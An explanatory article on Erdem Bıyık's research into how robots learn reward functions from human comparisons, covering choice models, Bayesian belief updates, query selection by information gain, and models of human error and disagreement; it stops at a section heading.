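# Erdem Bıyık's research on learning robot reward functions from human preferences

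## How a robot can learn a reward function from people's choices

A robot that plans its own movements needs a way to tell good movements from bad ones. Researchers often give it a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour higher the more the user wants it. Reinforcement learning, a family of trial-and-error methods, can then find behaviour that scores well. In preference-based reward learning, a person watches two or more runs of the robot and picks the best one, and an algorithm infers which reward function would explain the person's choices.

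Erdem Bıyık, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC), has published research on learning robot reward functions from human preferences since 2018. According to his curriculum vitae, he began a doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford under the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh in September 2017 and finished it in June 2022. He then spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, working with Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan. In August 2023 he joined USC, where he leads the Learning and Interactive Robot Autonomy Lab. Nearly all of his papers have co-authors, who share credit for the results.

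### Why ask for comparisons

For some tasks, an engineer can write the reward function by hand. A program can check whether a plate has reached the sink, for example, but it is much harder to specify how the robot should get the plate there. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) opens with a household robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table. Someone has to decide how far the robot should stay from obstacles, how quickly it should move, and whether it should take precautions in case it drops something. The answers vary from one household to the next, so an engineer can't settle them at the factory. Nor can a designer foresee every situation in which the robot will have to trade one of these concerns against another.

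In inverse reinforcement learning, the older alternative, a person demonstrates the task, for instance by steering the robot remotely, and an algorithm looks for a reward function under which those demonstrations would be close to the best possible behaviour. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), Bıyık objected that people's demonstrations are rarely that good. A robot arm with many joints is difficult to steer, good demonstrations can take expertise, and people's habits and biases make them act differently from how they want to. Even an expert drone pilot will struggle to fly a set path as quickly as the drone allows, according to a Stanford AI Lab blog post on Bıyık's early work.

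Better controls would weaken that objection, but not a second one, which comes from driving. A car has few controls and most adults can operate it, so lack of skill is hardly the obstacle. Yet people may not want to ride in a car that drives as they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the common assumption that aggressive drivers want aggressive cars and defensive drivers want defensive ones. They found that users tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own. If that is right, even a flawless record of how someone drives would yield the wrong reward function for that person as a passenger. No amount of demonstration seems able to fix this, which makes it the stronger of Bıyık's arguments.

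A person could also watch the robot and score each run, but precise scores are hard to give. The Stanford AI Lab post gives the example of watching a robot grasp an object and then being asked, "On a scale of 0 to 10, how good was that?" Few people could say with confidence whether a grasp deserved a 6 or a 7, or give the same number a day later. This is much less of a problem with coarse labels. Bıyık later used labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", alongside comparisons, in research on the walking patterns of a lower-body exoskeleton.

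Comparisons avoid both difficulties because the person doesn't have to operate the robot or put a number on anything. The Stanford AI Lab post also cites older psychological research finding that people answer such questions fairly reliably when there are only a few options. But someone whose biases distort a demonstration may bring the same biases to a comparison, and two nearly identical runs are hard for anyone to tell apart.

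There is limited direct evidence that users find comparisons less work. In one experiment in his thesis, Bıyık compared standard inverse reinforcement learning with DemPref, a method that starts from demonstrations and refines the result with comparisons. Users rated the robot trained with DemPref as significantly better at the task and preferred training it that way, but he found no evidence that they thought DemPref was easier to use. Because DemPref users also gave demonstrations, the experiment cannot show how much effort comparisons take on their own, but it is stronger evidence that comparisons improve results than that they are easier for users.

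### From features to a choice

The mathematics starts from a trajectory, which is one complete run of robot behaviour, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. Engineers describe each trajectory by a short list of features, or measured properties. For a car these might be its speed, its alignment with the lane and its distance to the closest other car. Each feature has a weight that says how much it counts, and the reward is the weighted sum:

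R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, Φ(ξ) is its list of features, and w is the list of weights. The engineers choose Φ in advance, so learning the reward function means learning w.

A hypothetical passenger cares about two features, speed and distance to the nearest car, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights of 1 and 3. A trajectory with a speed of 0.9 and a distance of 0.2 has a reward of 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.5. A slower trajectory with a speed of 0.5 and a distance of 0.6 has a reward of 0.5 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.3, which is 0.8 higher. The passenger's choices can reveal only such differences in reward, because adding 100 to the reward of every trajectory would not change any choice.

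A weighted sum of features restricts the preferences a reward function can represent. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that plays a variant of mini-golf with eight targets, which different users value differently. With a linear reward, engineers would need several features to capture every possible ordering of the targets, such as the distance from the ball to each one. A more flexible function could do it with two features, the speed and angle of the shot. The linear form is still useful when a robot must learn from a few dozen answers, because it leaves few numbers to learn.

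The robot gathers its data through preference queries. A preference query is a question that shows a person two or more trajectories and asks which is best. If people never erred, each answer would simply rule out every w that ranks the trajectories the other way. People do err, so the method needs a choice model, a formula for the probability that a person with given preferences picks each option. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. For trajectories A and B it reads:

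P(person picks A) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

The odds of picking an option therefore grow exponentially with its reward advantage. When two options have equal rewards, the person picks each 50% of the time. An advantage of 1 raises the probability of picking the better option to about 73%, an advantage of 2 to 88%, and an advantage of 3 to 95%. The invented passenger, for whom the slower run has an advantage of 0.8, would choose it about 69% of the time. So the model predicts frequent mistakes when the rewards are close and rare ones when they are far apart. Each additional option adds one term to the denominator. Some other choice models describe particular human biases better.

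### From a choice to a belief

The robot does not settle on a single w after each answer. It keeps a belief, a probability distribution over possible reward functions, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

new belief in w ∝ P(answer | question, w) × old belief in w

For each candidate w, the program calculates how probable the person's answer would have been if that w were the true one, and multiplies the old belief in that w by this probability. It then rescales the beliefs so that they add up to 100%. This raises the belief in candidates that made the answer likely and lowers it in the others. Since w can usually take infinitely many values, in practice the program uses a large random sample of them.

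Suppose a robot has only two hypotheses about its user, "fast" and "careful", and assigns each a probability of 50%. If "fast" is true, the reward for a quick trajectory is 1 higher than for a careful one. If "careful" is true, it is 1 lower. The robot shows the user one trajectory of each kind, and the user picks the quick one. The Bradley-Terry model gives that choice a probability of 73% if "fast" is true and 27% if "careful" is true. Because the two hypotheses were equally likely before the choice, the probability of "fast" is now 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27), or about 73%.

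The robot asks again, and the user again picks the quick trajectory. The calculation repeats, starting from 73% and 27%. 0.73 × 0.73 is about 0.53, and 0.27 × 0.27 is about 0.07, for a total of about 0.61 before rounding. Dividing the first product by the total, using the unrounded values, gives about 88%. The last column of the table shows the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

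| Choices of the quick trajectory, with none for the careful one | Odds of "fast" against "careful" | Belief in "fast" | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 0.84 bits |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 0.53 bits |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% | 0.28 bits |

If the user had picked the careful trajectory the second time, the belief would have returned to exactly 50%. Under the model, one of the two answers would be a mistake, but nothing in the answers shows which. This tolerance for error is the choice model's main advantage. A method that took each answer as certain would have ruled out "careful" after the first click and could never have restored it.

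The calculation also assumes, as Bıyık states in his thesis, that each answer depends only on the current question and the person's weights, not on earlier questions. This assumption fails if the person grows tired or works out what they want while watching. The problem is clearest when a question is repeated, because a person who misjudged two trajectories the first time may well misjudge them the same way again. The second answer should then count for less than it does in the table.

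### One bit at a time

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues point out that a choice between two trajectories carries at most one bit of information, because it has only two possible outcomes. To single out one reward function among a thousand equally likely candidates, a robot would therefore need at least ten answers, even if the person never made a mistake and every question split the remaining candidates in half. Real answers carry much less than one bit. In the example above, the first answer removed 0.16 bits of uncertainty.

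A demonstration gives far more information than a comparison because it records what the person did at every moment of the task. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, an overview from 2025, Bıyık acknowledges that comparisons spare people from demonstrating but often require many more rounds of interaction, which is itself impractical for ordinary users. The case for comparisons therefore depends on how many questions the robot must ask and how informative they are. If the two trajectories in the example had differed by a reward advantage of 3 under each hypothesis, a single answer would have moved the belief to 95%. If the advantage had been 0, even a hundred answers would not have changed the belief.

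Developers of language models use the same basic idea on a much larger scale. They call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a system on a reward learned from people's judgments. Bıyık's overview describes RLHF as the more recent name for preference-based learning. The reward in RLHF is typically a neural network, and Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues say such networks usually need tens of thousands of comparisons, far more than the owner of one robot will make.

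Robotics researchers have instead tried to learn more from each question. Bıyık's work builds on the approach in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, which Dorsa Sadigh, Anca Dragan, Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia presented in July 2017, two months before he began his doctorate. Their program composed new trajectories for each comparison, subject to the physics of the vehicle and with other moving agents around it. It chose which comparison to show the person next by volume removal, a score that favours questions whose possible answers the robot's model rates as equally likely. The team proved a bound on the number of rounds the method needs to converge. In simulated driving, it reached the desired reward function faster than versions that did not choose their questions or did not compose new trajectories for them. The team then tested it with people.

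Bıyık's first paper on the subject, written with Sadigh in 2018, kept the linear reward, the choice model and the Bayesian update from the 2017 method. That method was inconvenient because the computer had to solve a new optimisation problem before it could show the person each pair of trajectories, so Bıyık and Sadigh had the computer prepare the pairs in batches.

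## Choosing questions that people can answer

Bıyık and Sadigh's 2018 batch method saved computing time but still picked questions by volume removal. Volume removal is an acquisition function, a score that ranks possible questions before the robot asks one. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues proved that volume removal gives its top score to a choice between two identical trajectories, which cannot teach the robot anything.

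### Why a useless question can score highest

To score a question by volume removal, the program draws a large sample of reward functions from its belief, calculates the probability of each answer under each of them with the Bradley-Terry model, and averages the results:

volume-removal score = 1 − sum of (average probability of each answer)²

With two options, the score is at most 0.5, which it reaches when both answers have an average probability of 50%. Two identical trajectories always meet this condition, but only because the person has to guess, so the robot can't predict the answer.

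Nearly identical trajectories cause the same problem. Suppose a household robot knows only that its user wants it to move at between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal would split this range in half by asking the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, but few people could tell these speeds apart by watching.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the many local peaks in the optimisation problem. The solver tended to stop at one of these instead of reaching the global optimum, and the question there was at least somewhat informative.

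Their replacement was information gain, an acquisition function that measures how many bits an answer is expected to reveal about the reward function:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the reward function

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will pick. The second is the person's own uncertainty when choosing. A 50/50 choice has 1 bit of uncertainty and a 95/5 choice has about 0.29 bits.

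In the earlier example, the robot assigns equal probability to its user being "fast" or "careful". Question A shows two identical trajectories. Question B shows a very quick one and a very careful one, so either type of user would pick the matching trajectory 95% of the time.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the first option if "fast" is true | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of picking the first option if "careful" is true | 50% | 5% |
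| Average of the two | 50% | 50% |
| Volume-removal score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Robot's uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Person's uncertainty | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

Volume removal cannot distinguish between the two questions, while information gain ranks question A last among all possible questions. Information gain needs no bonus for ease and takes about as long to compute as volume removal. But "easy" only means that the choice model predicts a confident answer. If two trajectories differ greatly in reward, the program will rate the question as easy even when the difference is hard to see on a screen.

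### Tests with simulated and real users

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two scores on simulated users, programs that answer preference queries according to a known reward function. They drew 100 random reward functions for each of four environments: an abstract linear system, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a simulated Fetch robot arm reaching past an obstacle. To choose each question, the learning algorithm searched a list of 500,000 pairs of trajectories made from random actions. The team measured learning by alignment, which is 1 when the learned weights point in the same direction as the true ones.

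Learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four environments. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes, especially on the early questions. But they made only slightly fewer than with randomly chosen questions, so much of the difference in mistakes reflects how hard the volume-removal questions were.

The team then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a random order, without knowing which method produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they could not tell apart, and this difference was significant in driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005).

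At the end of the two simulations, participants watched one trajectory optimised for each learned reward function. They significantly preferred the one whose reward function was learned using information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers left the Fetch robot out of this comparison because optimising its trajectories would have taken too long. They had asked all participants to rank the features beforehand to make their answers more consistent. Untrained owners at home might therefore give noisier answers.

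In his 2025 overview, Bıyık wrote that information gain had improved data efficiency tenfold over the baselines of the time, such as volume removal. He cited the 2019 paper, but its text does not give that ratio. The figure presumably comes from the paper's learning curves, which plot alignment against the number of questions for simulated users. Calculating a ratio from such curves requires choosing a level of alignment and counting how many questions each method took to reach it, and the result can change with the level and the environment. The study with people could not have measured a tenfold gain, because everyone answered the same number of questions from both methods.

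### When to stop, and what greedy questioning guarantees

Information gain is measured in bits, so a designer can weigh it against the effort of answering. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, which might represent the user's time. The robot asks the question with the largest information gain minus penalty, and stops when this difference is negative for every question.

They present this rule as optimal, which requires two conditions to hold. The first, which does hold, is that as long as some question is worth more than its cost, asking it is better on average than stopping. The second is that once no single question is worth its cost, no series of questions is either. To prove the second, they add up what each later question would reveal if asked now, and argue that the series cannot reveal more than that sum. This is true of a list of questions fixed in advance, but the robot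 picks each question after seeing the earlier answers, and an answer can make a later question more valuable.

A small invented case shows the gap. Half of a robot's possible users care about its speed and half about how high it carries plates. Within each group, half want more and half want less. Every question costs 0.6 bits, and the robot has three to choose from:

- A question about speed gets a clear answer from the speed group and a coin toss from the height group, so it is worth 0.5 bits.
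- A question about height is worth 0.5 bits for the same reason.
- A question about noise, on which the groups happen to differ, identifies the user's group with 89% accuracy. It is also worth 0.5 bits.

Under the rule, the robot stops at once. But if it asks about noise and then about whichever property the user probably cares about, the second question is worth 0.89 bits, and the two together yield 1.39 bits for a cost of 1.2. The proof therefore does not cover a robot that adapts its questions to earlier answers. If the choice model is right, the robot can stop too early under this rule, but it will never ask a question whose cost exceeds its value in bits.

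The same difficulty invalidated a broader guarantee. All these methods are greedy, meaning they choose the best next question without planning later ones, because finding the best full plan is computationally intractable. The 2019 paper included a theorem that greedy questioning would be nearly as informative as the best possible series if the robot asked more questions. For example, it would be at least 95% as informative with about three times as many.

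In the journal paper that followed, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues wrote that information gain has no such guarantee. It is submodular but not adaptive submodular. A submodular score has diminishing returns on a fixed list, which means that a question adds no more to a long list than to a short one. Adaptive submodularity (Golovin and Krause, *Adaptive Submodularity*, 2010) is stricter and requires that a question's expected benefit never rise, whatever answers have come in. Information gain fails this condition in the example above, where the value of the speed question can rise from 0.5 to 0.89 bits after one answer.

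*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) makes the same correction for questions that ask people to rank several options, stating that greedy choices are not guaranteed to come within any constant factor of the best. The stopping rule's proof has the same gap but is unchanged in the journal paper. The loss may be small in practice. When the team set the costs using 100 simulated users and tested the rule on 100 others, the rule stopped with a nearly optimal total of information minus cost in all four environments.

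### Starting from a demonstration

The journal paper was mainly about DemPref, a program that uses the person's demonstration to form a rough initial belief about the weights, then refines that belief using comparisons. It gives the demonstration little influence because people often control robots badly.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that the demonstration should come before the questions because the robot can tailor only the questions. The demonstration carries the same information whenever it arrives, so putting it first lets the robot ask about what it left unclear. This argument always holds for a single question, because the robot could ignore the demonstration and ask what it would have asked anyway. It is less certain when the robot asks several questions, choosing each one as the best next question, because the best first question may not begin the best series. In 100 simulated runs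 per environment, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better.

Having a demonstration at all mattered much more. With one demonstration, DemPref needed 10 questions to reach an alignment that, without one, took 30 in the driving simulator, 35 in a lunar-landing game and 20 on the simulated Fetch arm. A planning program produced these demonstrations using the true reward function, so demonstrations from a person would probably save fewer questions. More demonstrations did not always help, and on the Fetch arm three led to slower learning than one. The researchers attributed this to the lower quality of demonstrations for that task.

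They also ran a 15-person study, which Bıyık describes in his thesis. Each participant trained a physical Fetch arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. They did this once with five demonstrations and standard inverse reinforcement learning, and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 questions. Participants significantly preferred DemPref, both for how the robot did the task and as a system to use again (p < 0.05). With demonstrations alone, the learned reward often put so much weight on avoiding the block that the arm did not try to reach a goal near it.

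Many participants had struggled to steer the arm, yet participants did not rate DemPref as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Several complained about waiting for questions, which took about 45 seconds each to generate, and one found the comparisons hard to understand. The study used volume removal to choose its questions, so it can't show whether information gain would have changed the ratings. The journal paper also cites later work by Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, which found that questions chosen by information gain can leave people thinking the robot hasn't learned things that it has.

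### Shorter waits

Batch selection shortens these delays by spreading the computing work over several questions, but it chooses each question before the others in the batch have been answered. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) used batches of ten, drawn from a shortlist of 200.

The ten highest-scoring questions are a poor batch because they tend to be near copies of one another. Checking every set of ten from a shortlist of 200 would take about 22 quadrillion evaluations. One shortcut from the early work, successive elimination, finds the two most similar questions on the shortlist, discards the less informative one, and repeats until ten remain.

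In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), Biyik, Anari and Sadigh cited the DemPref users' complaints and added a method based on determinantal point processes, probability models that favour varied sets. For two questions, the model multiplies their informativeness scores and subtracts a term that grows with their similarity. This value is zero for two identical questions, however informative each one is. The program builds its batch by repeatedly adding the question that raises the value most. In simulations, this method learned fastest in four of five environments, and successive elimination was fastest in the fifth, the lunar lander.

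| Environment | One question at a time | Batches of ten, using the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 36 seconds per question | 3.3 seconds per question |
| Tossing | 46 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Lunar lander | 69 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Swimming robot | 146 seconds | 3.3 seconds |

These times are averages, so a person still waits about half a minute for each batch and then answers ten questions without a pause. The comparison also favors batching because the one-at-a-time program searched a continuous space of trajectories, while the batch program picked from a ready-made list, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that batching would save time even with the same list, because the program would score the candidates and sample from its belief only once per batch.

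Larger batches need more questions in total, because fewer recent answers are available when each question is chosen. In a test with ten people, who each answered 150 questions per task, about 70 were enough for sensible driving and 100 for tossing. That test used successive elimination and volume removal, so it is better evidence for batching in general than for the newer method.

### Learning behaviour instead of exact weights

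Choosing questions by information gain gives equal priority to reducing uncertainty about every weight. But a weight that matters only in rare situations hardly affects what the robot does, and very different weights can produce the same behaviour, so questions that distinguish between such weights waste the user's time.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer define what it means for two reward functions to agree. The true reward function is unknown, so the program compares candidates with one another. For each possible question and each answer the person might give, it estimates how well two candidates drawn from the belief updated with that answer would agree. It asks the question with the highest expected agreement. Once all plausible candidates lead to the same behaviour, further questions add nothing,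 even if the weights remain uncertain.

The team tried three definitions of agreement. Under the first, two reward functions agree if they predict the same answers to a set of comparisons, and under the second, if they rank a set of trajectories similarly. The third uses EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy. Information gain is a special case of the framework in which the program's confidence in the weights replaces agreement.

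The approach is most useful when a robot learns in one place and works in another. A designer can collect answers in a simulator but measure agreement on trajectories from the real robot, so the questions focus on what will matter when the real robot is working. Ellis and colleagues tested the approach in an artificial environment, a simulated assistive robot and a language task. They report improvements of up to 85% over choosing questions by information gain in learning rewards that transfer to new settings. The designer needs to know roughly what the new settings will look like.

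### Information gain for neural networks

Calculating information gain requires many samples from the belief. This is manageable with a handful of weights. A reward model, which is a neural network trained to act as a reward function, may have thousands, so sampling takes much more computation. A common workaround is to train several networks separately and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

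Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, introduced PreferenceEKF, a method that requires less computation. It first trains one network on a small set of comparisons and records how its parameters change. From this record it extracts 200 directions in which the parameters can vary together, then represents each candidate network by 200 numbers, one for each direction. The belief over these numbers is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution.

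After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the belief. Engineers have long used such filters to track a hidden quantity, such as a vehicle's position, from noisy measurements. Here the filter tracks the 200 numbers, and each answer is a measurement. It approximates the Bradley-Terry model with a straight line near its current estimate, which makes the update quick to compute. The program can then draw 100 candidate networks from the belief and use them to find the question with the most information gain. Each update uses only the latest answer, while the rival methods retrain on every answer so far.

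Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other methods on 12 tasks from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded runs from simulated tasks such as walking, twirling a pen and navigating a maze. Each method could ask 60 questions per task. Averaged over the tasks, PreferenceEKF predicted held-out answers at least as well as all four. It ran about five times faster than an ensemble of five networks and over 40 times faster than the slowest of the four. Some of its advantage comes from how it represents uncertainty, since it also matched or beat the other methods when it picked questions at random. Its better predictions did not clearly lead to better behaviour. Policies trained on the rewards from all the active methods performed similarly, and did as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward.

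For the main experiments, a program generated the preference labels by scoring each trajectory with the benchmark's reward and choosing according to the Bradley-Terry model. The learner assumed the same model, so its model of human error was guaranteed to match the way the labels were generated. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from crowd workers instead, none of the methods predicted the workers' answers well. They attribute this to disagreement among the workers, which a belief with a single peak cannot represent.

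## Modelling human error and letting people say more

The Bradley-Terry model assumes a single reward function, so it cannot represent disagreement like that among Zhou and Bıyık's crowd workers. Users may also see no difference between two trajectories, or consistently misjudge risks in the same direction. Since 2019, Bıyık and his co-authors have adapted the choice model to cases like these and let people say more than "A" or "B".

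### Near-ties and strong preferences

A person who can't tell two trajectories apart has to guess, and the robot then learns from the guess as if it were a preference. In their 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues added a third answer, "about equal". Its probability depends on a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that the person can perceive:

P(person picks A) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A))]

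P("about equal") = [exp(2δ) − 1] × P(person picks A) × P(person picks B)

If δ is 0, the person notices every difference and the formulas reduce to the Bradley-Terry model. The table uses δ = 1, as the team did in its simulations.

| Reward advantage of the better trajectory | Picks the better one | "About equal" | Picks the worse one | Picks the worse one if forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
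| 0 (a tie) | 27% | 46% | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 27% |
| 3 | 88% | 10% | 2% | 5% |

An answer of "about equal" is also informative. The hypothetical passenger from earlier compared two runs that traded 0.4 of speed for 0.4 of distance. If the passenger had called them about equal, the robot would have learned that speed and distance have similar weights.

With simulated users, offering "about equal" as a third answer reduced mistakes and sped up learning. To test whether the "about equal" answers themselves helped, the team ran a version that discarded them. This slowed learning in the driving, tossing and Fetch simulations but barely changed it in the abstract linear system.

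Thresholds differ between people, so the researchers also simulated users with random thresholds δ between 0 and 2. The program inferred each user's threshold along with the weights. It learned more slowly than when it knew the threshold, but still faster than with forced choices. The team's studies with real people used only forced choices.

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the three answers with a slider. Its ends mean a strong preference for one trajectory or the other, and its middle means no preference. Without noise, the model is:

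slider position = [R(A) − R(B)] / (s × largest possible reward gap), limited to between −1 and 1

The number s, between 0 and 1, describes how readily a person moves the slider all the way. Someone with s = 0.5 moves it all the way once the difference reaches half of its largest possible value.

The passenger's weights were 1 for speed and 3 for distance. If every combination of the two features is possible, the largest reward gap is 4. The slower run's reward was 0.8 higher, so with s = 0.5 the passenger would move the slider to 0.8 / (0.5 × 4) = 0.4. An ordinary comparison would show only that distance has the larger weight. If s is known and neither weight can be negative, this one slider answer shows that distance counts exactly three times as much as speed. But wrongly assuming s = 1 would give speed a weight of zero. The program therefore infers s together with the weights, and allows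 for random error in where people place the slider.

In a simulated driving task with ten features, the slider raised alignment by about 0.1 after 20 questions chosen by information gain. The robot's behaviour hardly improved, because it already earned at least 97% of the best possible reward with three answers.

Wilde and colleagues then ran two online studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which participants trained a Fetch robot to serve a drink. Each person answered ten questions per method. The slider led to better predictions of people's answers to new questions (p < 0.001). In the second study, the log-likelihood of ten new slider answers was −28.8 after training with the slider and −46.0 after training with questions that had three possible answers. Values closer to zero are better. A model that rated all 21 slider positions equally likely would score about −30, assuming natural logarithms,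 so the predictions after slider training were hardly better than random guessing.

Participants found the three answers easier to give than the slider, rating them 4.6 out of 5 for ease in the second study, against 3.6 for the slider. They were about equally satisfied with the final trajectories. The researchers suggest that ten questions of either kind were enough for this task, so a harder task might show a difference. Based on a pilot with three people, they had set the standard deviation of the slider error at 0.35, on a scale from −1 to 1. They acknowledge that their model of users may be inaccurate, given such a high value.

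### People who misjudge risk

More noise in the Bradley-Terry model only brings the odds closer to 50/50, so the model can't describe cases where most people pick the option with the lower expected reward. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), Kwon, Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a choice between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, yet people tend to take the $100.

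Behavioural economists explain such choices with cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort both rewards and probabilities before comparing their options:

felt value = Rᵃ for a gain, and −λ(−R)ᵇ for a loss

felt probability = pᶜ / [pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ]^(1/c)

When a and b are below 1, an extra $100 feels smaller on top of $1,000 than on top of nothing. When λ is above 1, losses count for more than equal gains. When c is below 1, small probabilities feel larger than they are and large ones feel smaller. Losses can have their own value of c. When there are several outcomes, the theory applies the formula to running totals of their probabilities.

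With c = 0.6, for instance, an 80% chance feels like about 60%, so the gamble seems worth about $78 and the certain $100 looks better. A 5% chance feels like about 13%. Kwon and colleagues used these distorted values to calculate each option's expected reward, then put the results into the usual exponential choice formula.

They first surveyed 30 people about approaching a yellow light in a rental car. Running a red light would bring a $500 ticket, but stopping would make them return the car late, which also carried a fine. Most people chose to stop whether the chance of a red light was 95% or 5%, although accelerating had the higher expected reward in the 5% case. The risk-aware model matched their choices much better in that case (p < 0.001) but no better in the 95% case, where stopping was the right decision.

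A second survey asked 50 people about building a tower of cups with a robot. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one collapsed 80% of the time and otherwise earned 105 points, for an average of 21. Most people chose the stable tower, and again only the risk-aware model predicted this. But the team scored both models on the same choices it had used to fit them. Since the risk-aware model includes the simpler one as a special case, it was almost certain to score at least as well.

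A lab experiment with ten people gives stronger evidence, because the robot acted on its predictions. Participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The robot that assumed noisily rational partners predicted the unstable tower and often reached for the cup its partner wanted. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance (both p < 0.05).

The two towers differed by only one point on average, so it is debatable whether preferring the stable one was a mistake. Some participants may have disliked gambling. Whether a choice reflects a mistake or a preference doesn't matter to a robot that only predicts which cup someone will take, but it matters to a robot that is learning a reward function. A driver who stops at a yellow light may overestimate the chance of a ticket or may hate tickets, and a robot can't tell which from the choice alone. Kwon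 and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the robot the rewards and probabilities in advance. Their experiments therefore support using the model to predict what people will do, but leave open how well it would work for inferring what they want.

### Several people, several goals

The models above assume that all the answers come from one reward function. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* drops this assumption. Its example is a robot putting away a banana. The top shelf has space but usually holds cooked meals, the middle shelf is for fruit but is full, and the bottom shelf has space but holds toys. People disagree about the best shelf, so a single reward function fitted to all their answers may suit none of them.

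The researchers instead fit a mixture, which consists of several reward functions and the share of answers that comes from each. The answers aren't labelled with the reward function that produced them. Comparisons of two options can fail to separate the reward functions. In a simplified version of the shelf problem, half of one group ranks the shelves top, middle, bottom and the other half ranks them in reverse, while everyone in a second group is indifferent and picks at random. Both groups would, on average, split evenly between any two shelves.

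| Question | Two opposed halves | Everyone indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Top or middle? | 50% each | 50% each |
| Middle or bottom? | 50% each | 50% each |
| Top or bottom? | 50% each | 50% each |
| Which of the three is best? | 50% top, 0% middle, 50% bottom | 33% each |

The results of the two-way questions will look the same for both groups, however many people answer. The three-way question distinguishes the groups because nobody in the divided group puts the middle shelf first.

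A result from MIT, in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025), shows that this is a general problem with two-way choices. In the model the team studied, people's scores for a set of items follow a multidimensional bell curve and can be correlated, so that people who like one item also tend to like another. The team proved that with three or more items, infinitely many patterns of correlation produce the same two-way choices, whereas best-of-three choices determine the averages and correlations uniquely, apart from an arbitrary zero point and scale. The team presented the work at a machine-learning conference in April 2026 (Nadis, 2026, *When it comes to predicting people's preferences*). The theorem covers bell curves, not mixtures of a few reward functions, so it supports offering people more than two options but doesn't show how many a mixture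 needs.

"Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings" applies an earlier theorem about full rankings to mixtures of reward functions. The theorem guarantees that rankings of six items are enough to identify two reward functions, and rankings of eight are enough for up to six. The method models a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best of six trajectories, then the best of the remaining five, and so on. Six items have 720 possible orders, so a ranking can carry up to 9.5 bits of information, compared with one bit for a two-way choice.

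The team simulated 100 pairs of users with different reward functions. With more rankings, the error of the two-function model fell, while the typical error of a single reward function stayed about the same. In one study, 24 people ranked runs of a lunar-landing game after the researchers told them either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. The researchers did not give the program these instructions. Another 26 people worked in pairs on the banana task. These studies mainly compared ways of choosing questions, and choosing them by information gain matched the final accuracy of random questions with about 35% fewer rankings in the game and 10% fewer in the banana task.

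Two-way choices would be less of a problem if each answer were linked to the person who gave it. The robot could then learn that the people who prefer the top shelf to the middle one also prefer the middle one to the bottom one. The researchers decided against sorting the data by person because this would leave less data for each reward function, and because one person can have several goals. A usually timid driver, for example, may drive aggressively when in a hurry. But a robot that has learned a mixture still has to work out which of its reward functions applies to its current user.

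People who want the same thing can also differ in how reliably they answer. In an appendix to their 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues describe a parameter β that multiplies every reward in the choice model. For a reward advantage of 1, a person with β = 0.5 picks the better trajectory 62% of the time, and one with β = 3 does so 95% of the time. If the robot knew these values, it could rely more on the second person's answers. With only one person, the robot couldn't tell a high β from large weights w. With several people who share the same weights, it could estimate their relative reliability from how consistently each person's answers fit the common reward function. The appendix explains how to learn such parameters along with the weights, but its simulations tested only the threshold δ.

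### Saying what to change

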